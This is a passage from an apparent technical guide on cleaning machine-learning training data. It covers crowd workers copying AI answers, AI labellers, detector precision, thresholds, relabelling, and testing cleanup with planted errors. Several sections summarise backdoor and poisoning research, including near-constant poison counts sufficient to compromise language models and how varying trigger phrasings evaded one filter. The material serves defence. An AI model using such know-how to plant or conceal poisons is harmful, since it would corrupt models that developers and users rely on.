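The top 5 percent of workers made 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, so a developer who knew who they were could remove most of the problem by excluding them. Existing safeguards rarely identify them. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended questions, and researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that Sehgal and colleagues could confirm had broken an explicit ban on AI.

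AI agents that complete whole tasks without a person are a separate concern. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey providers as probably not human, but 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggests that they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, since chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not given them the detector.

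Both comparisons suggest that the choice of platform is the most effective precaution. A developer can also include a few check pictures that people label correctly but popular AI models get wrong. A worker who repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as one of these models is probably copying them.

### Using AI models openly as labellers

If AI answers are good enough for workers to copy, a developer can also get them directly. Before Zhang and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's answers, the 2023 model's labels on the preference data they used were more closely related to a person's labels than two experts' labels were to each other. Current models are much stronger, and they are very likely more accurate than a typical crowd worker on ordinary photographs of frogs and trucks.

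Accuracy is lower when the answer depends on context. Yu and colleagues had six models judge from tweets how long each author would stay in a city, and agreement between the models was often poor. The researchers dropped the two models with the lowest agreement scores (both had a kappa below 0.2). The two highest scores, 0.53 and 0.56, belonged to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Related models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so a filter based on agreement can favour a family of similar models over a better model unrelated to them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows in a simulation that treating many AI reports as independent when they are based on the same piece of evidence leads to serious overconfidence. Five answers from one model, or from close relatives, should therefore count as little more than one vote.

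An AI labeller is most dangerous when it shares the faults of the data it is supposed to check. Suppose a developer is cleaning preference data in which people too often chose the longer answer. If the AI labeller also favours long answers, the trusted set will contain the same bias. When the developer calculates influence scores against that set, the biased pairs would appear helpful and the correct ones might be flagged. The same problem arises when an AI model produced the original labels and a related model checks them. In these cases, the trusted labels should come from people who work without AI.

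People and models often make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. *Scaling Public Health Text Annotation* (2025) compared GPT-4 and Mechanical Turk workers with experts on health-related tweets. GPT-4 tended to mislabel tweets with several overlapping clues, while the workers seemed better at interpreting the names of lesser-known medicines. Disagreement between the crowd and a model is therefore a useful sign that an expert should check the label.

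Yu and colleagues also looked for the reason when the workers' label for a tweet differed from the models' label. They rejected labels that rested on a clear misreading and discarded tweets whose meaning was unclear. This takes more effort than a vote, but it can correct a mistake that most of the workers share.

When there are too many items for people to label, a model can label them all and people can check the labels that matter most. Sehgal and colleagues had an OpenAI model classify 46,691 exchanges with ChatGPT. One researcher then labelled a random sample of 100 submissions and agreed with the model about which ones involved AI help, with a kappa of 0.76. The researchers also checked all 73 assisted submissions in which the model had found an explicit ban on AI, and confirmed 61. A random sample of 100 would have included too few such submissions to reveal that error rate.

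Replacing people with a model saves very little money when the trusted set is small. Suppose the developer of the ten-class set asks two workers and a model about each of the 360 candidates, instead of asking five workers. This saves 1,080 answers, or about $36 at ten seconds an answer and $12 an hour. If the workers are right 90 percent of the time, the model is right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three agree on about 277 pictures. The expert must then review the other 83 instead of about 30, and the extra review could easily cost more than $36.

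It is better to keep the five workers and add the model's label as a sixth opinion, hidden from anyone who has yet to label the picture. The expert would still review the pictures on which the workers disagree, and also those where the model's label differs from the crowd's. With a model that is right 95 percent of the time, that adds about 18 pictures, some of which all five workers may have mislabelled.

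## Acting on flagged examples and checking the result

A detector produces a list of suspects, and most of them may be sound. Suppose 1 percent of 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a detector has a true positive rate of 99.7 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, roughly the averages that Yang and colleagues report for SCR on CIFAR-10. It flags about 499 of the 500 poisons and 990 of the 49,500 sound examples, so two flags in three are wrong. In general,

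$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of the data that is corrupted, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. The same detector gives very different lists as $\pi$ changes:

| Share corrupted | Corrupted examples flagged | Sound examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,985 | 900 | 85% |
| 1% | 499 | 990 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 999 | 5% |

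If 1 percent of the data is poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.11 percent for nine in ten flags to be right. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that people still do not understand how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting false positives relative to the number of sound examples, because that shows how much work they create.

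### Setting the threshold

At ten seconds per example, one reviewer needs about four hours to check the 1,489 flags. If there is time for only 500, the reviewer checks the 500 most suspicious, and the score of the last one becomes the threshold. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detectors this way, by plotting the share of errors left against the share of the data reviewed. A perfect detector leaves no errors once the reviewer has checked as many examples as there are errors. After the same number of checks, Tan and colleagues' best score would have left 9 percent of the errors in CIFAR-100 and 46 percent in ImageNet.

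No detector performed best in all of Pickler and colleagues' tests. The most dependable score averaged the model's predicted probabilities for an example throughout training, then measured how far the recorded label's average fell below the highest average for any other class. It needs only one ordinary training run.

A developer who deletes flagged examples without reviewing them needs a different rule. If an example is bad with probability $p$, keeping a bad example costs $h$, and losing a sound one costs $v$, deletion pays when

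$$p > \frac{v}{v+h}.$$

If keeping a bad example does as much harm as deleting a good one, the developer should delete only examples that are more likely bad than good. If keeping a poisoned example does 50 times as much harm as deleting a good one, the developer should delete even those with a 2 percent chance of being poisoned.

The rule treats each bad example as doing its own share of harm. That is roughly true of label errors but not of poisons, as Goel, Prabhu and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024). They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, then retrained after removing a growing share of these errors. Accuracy on cats and dogs improved steadily. With 500 backdoor poisons, retraining brought no improvement until they had removed at least 80 percent of the poisons.

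Removing even 80 percent of the poisons can be far too little to stop an attack. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for image-text pairs that looks for examples that several measures all rank as suspicious. In one attack, the filter found 91 percent of the poisons, but removing only those left an attack success rate of 79 percent. Removing all of the poisons lowered it to 1.6 percent.

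The number of poisoned examples a detector misses can matter more than the share it misses. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If an attacker inserts 100,000 such documents, a detector that finds 99.7 percent of them still leaves 300.

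A developer cleaning up label errors can therefore stop when reviewers find too few errors to justify their time. Someone with good reason to suspect an attack should set a low threshold and accept losing many sound examples. Flags alone are not a good reason to suspect an attack, because TraceGuard also removed 5 to 20 percent of collections that contained no poison.

### Removing, relabelling or down-weighting

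George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of ways to handle mislabelled examples, in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. They trained about three million models on 19 text and tabular data sets labelled by imperfect automatic rules. In one set of tests, they gave the correct labels to the 10 percent of examples to which each detector gave the lowest trust scores. On most data sets, this improved the model more than correcting a random 10 percent.

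In the other tests, they removed the least trusted examples and used a validation set to choose how many, from none to 90 percent. With clean validation labels, removal usually beat training on everything. When the validation labels came from the same faulty rules as the training labels, removal brought no gain, and tuning usually led them to remove nothing. Both sets contained the same mistakes, so removing the mislabelled examples looked harmful. A trusted set is therefore useful for choosing how many examples to remove, even when the detector doesn't need one.

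George and colleagues used correct labels for their relabelling, as an expert reviewer might supply. Automatic relabelling is riskier, because every sound example on the list gets a wrong label. If a share $P$ of the flagged labels are wrong and the program suggests the right class for a share $a$ of those, relabelling reduces the number of errors only if

$$P > \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

A detector described by Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, gives a realistic value for $a$. It gives each example the most plausible other label and checks whether the pattern of its gradient then fits that class better than it fitted the recorded one. The suggested label was right for a median of 73 percent of the wrong labels. With $a$ at 0.73, precision must exceed 58 percent:

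| 1,000 flagged examples | Errors before | Errors after relabelling | Errors after removal | Sound examples lost by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% really wrong | 940 | 314 | 0 | 60 |
| 33% really wrong | 330 | 759 | 0 | 670 |

*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) introduced a more cautious method that changes labels gradually, and only once training is stable. It cut error rates by about 25 percent on average. The paper warns that copying labels from similar examples can spread errors when many labels are wrong. For example, if a group of seaplanes are all labelled "ship", a correctly labelled seaplane would be relabelled "ship" too.

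Developers can also discard a suspect label and train the model on the picture alone. This preserves unusual pictures, but a poisoned picture still contains whatever the attacker put there. Relabelling doesn't help against clean-label poisons either.

Down-weighting suits uncertain label errors because it avoids a sharp cutoff between examples with nearly equal scores. It is a poor choice for confirmed or strongly suspected poisons, which should be removed. Five hundred poisons with a weight of 0.1 each have the same total weight in the loss as 50 at full weight, and the Narcissus attack described earlier used only 25.

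A developer who has found only some of the poisons may still be able to repair the trained model. Goel and colleagues tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known poisons than to the other data. It removed the backdoor with only 10 percent of the poisons identified, probably because a few weights held most of the backdoor. But it lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points, and it did not help when the labels of cats and dogs had been swapped.

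### Losing rare but sound examples

Removing flagged examples can make a model worse. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) reports that removing flagged apps never improved the model. Removing the few apps that the detection methods agreed on lowered the AUC by 0.0003, while removing every app that at least one method flagged lowered it by 0.023, evidently because many of those apps carried useful information.

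Rare examples are at particular risk of being removed, since they are hard for a model to learn for much the same reason that mislabelled ones are. In George and colleagues' tests, detectors usually removed a larger share of the rarest class than of the most common one. Filtering each class separately, so that each kept the same share of its examples, made no consistent difference to the final model. Such a quota preserves the size of a class, but the filter can still remove its unusual members, such as every seaplane in the class "aircraft".

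The simplest check is to calculate the share flagged in each class and known subgroup before deleting anything. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of the data overall but 60 of the 200 pictures in one class. An expert should look at those 60. If most are sound, the detector is probably flagging them because they are rare, and the developer should raise the threshold for that class. If most have wrong labels, the class may need relabelling. If the expert sees nothing wrong but the developer suspects clean-label poisoning, it is safer to remove the pictures and collect replacements from a source the attacker cannot reach.

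After retraining, the developer should also compare accuracy class by class, because overall accuracy can hide a loss in one class, as it did with SCR. However, with 20 test pictures per class, only a large loss can be distinguished from chance variation.

### Keeping some trusted examples for the test

The trusted examples used to guide the cleaning cannot also be used to measure its success. A detector that removes whatever raises the loss on 200 trusted examples will tend to lower the loss on those 200, and it can do so partly by removing sound examples that happen to conflict with them.

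Repeated tuning causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 20 thresholds and measures each resulting model on the same 100 examples. If every model has a true accuracy of 90 percent, each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the measurement errors were independent, the best of the 20 models would score about 95 or 96 percent by luck. Models trained on nearly the same data make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, but each further trial still makes the best score less reliable.

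Cleanlab's *Improving ML Performance via Data Curation with Train vs Test Splits*, a tutorial for software that implements Confident Learning, recommends tuning on a separate validation set and keeping test data out of every step of cleaning the training data. It also recommends correcting the test labels by hand. Errors left in the test labels can hide a real improvement. The Google Play paper gives this as one reason for its disappointing results, since its test labels contained the same errors as its training labels.

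The tutorial's example shows how little a small test can prove. Cleanlab used students' exam records, removed 11 wrongly labelled students from a test set of 134, and cleaned the training data automatically. Accuracy rose from 78.0 to 78.9 percent, a difference of one student among the 123 left in the test set.

How to divide the trusted examples depends on what the detector needs. With 400 verified examples from ten classes, reasonable splits would be:

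| Detector | For detection | For tuning | For the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 0 | 150 | 250 |
| Influence aimed at one known bias | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| SCR | 300 | 0 (use the published settings) | 100 |

Each part should contain every class. No example or near-duplicate should appear in two parts, and no test examples should remain in the training data. Cleanlab found 14 training records that exactly duplicated test records.

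Testing the original and cleaned models on the same examples makes a small test more informative. Suppose that on 200 examples, the cleaned model gets 14 right that the original gets wrong, and the original gets 4 right that the cleaned model gets wrong. Accuracy has risen by 5 percentage points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time.

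### Planting known errors

Planted errors, already useful for choosing a detector and sizing the trusted set, can also test the whole process. The developer works on a copy of the training data:

1. Corrupt about 200 examples in the way the developer expects real errors to look, and record which ones.
2. Run the detector with its threshold already fixed, and count how many planted errors it flags. If it finds 170 of 200, its true positive rate for such errors is probably between 80 and 90 percent.
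3. Remove everything flagged and retrain with the same settings.
4. Remove the same number of examples at random from each class, and retrain again.
5. Compare both models with one trained on the whole copy, using the final test examples. Repeat the training a few times, since results vary from run to run.

Afterwards, the developer must discard the copy, so that the planted errors do not end up in the real model.

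Removing the same number of examples at random shows whether the choice of examples made the difference. In 22 tests with wrong labels, Li, Fan and colleagues found that removing the flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average, while random removal changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. For a planted backdoor, the developer should also compare attack success rates, after confirming that the attack works without a defence. One of the attacks used to test TraceGuard succeeded only 0.02 percent of the time before any filtering, so its failure afterwards was not evidence that the filtering worked.

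The planted errors can show how many real ones remain only if the real errors are equally easy to find. In that case, if the detector finds 97 percent of the planted errors and reviewers confirm 400 real ones, there should be about 412 real errors in total. On photographs of 1,000 species, Li, Fan and colleagues' detector found 97 percent of the labels changed to a random species but only 49 percent of those changed to a related one. If the real errors were of the second kind, the total would be about 816, and more than half would still be in the data. George and colleagues likewise found no clear relation between how well the cleaned models did with random errors and how well they did with errors from faulty rules.

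Planted poisons are an even weaker guide to an unknown attack. TraceGuard found every poison in one attack that repeated a phrase in its texts. When the attacker alternated between two phrasings, it found only 13 percent, and the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6 to 16.5 percent. Against another attack, it worked when 20 percent of the data was poisoned but missed the poisons at all four rates tested below 5 percent. A developer should therefore plant several kinds of attack at several rates, including the lowest rate at which each still works. Even then, nobody can measure the success rate of a real attack without knowing its trigger or target.
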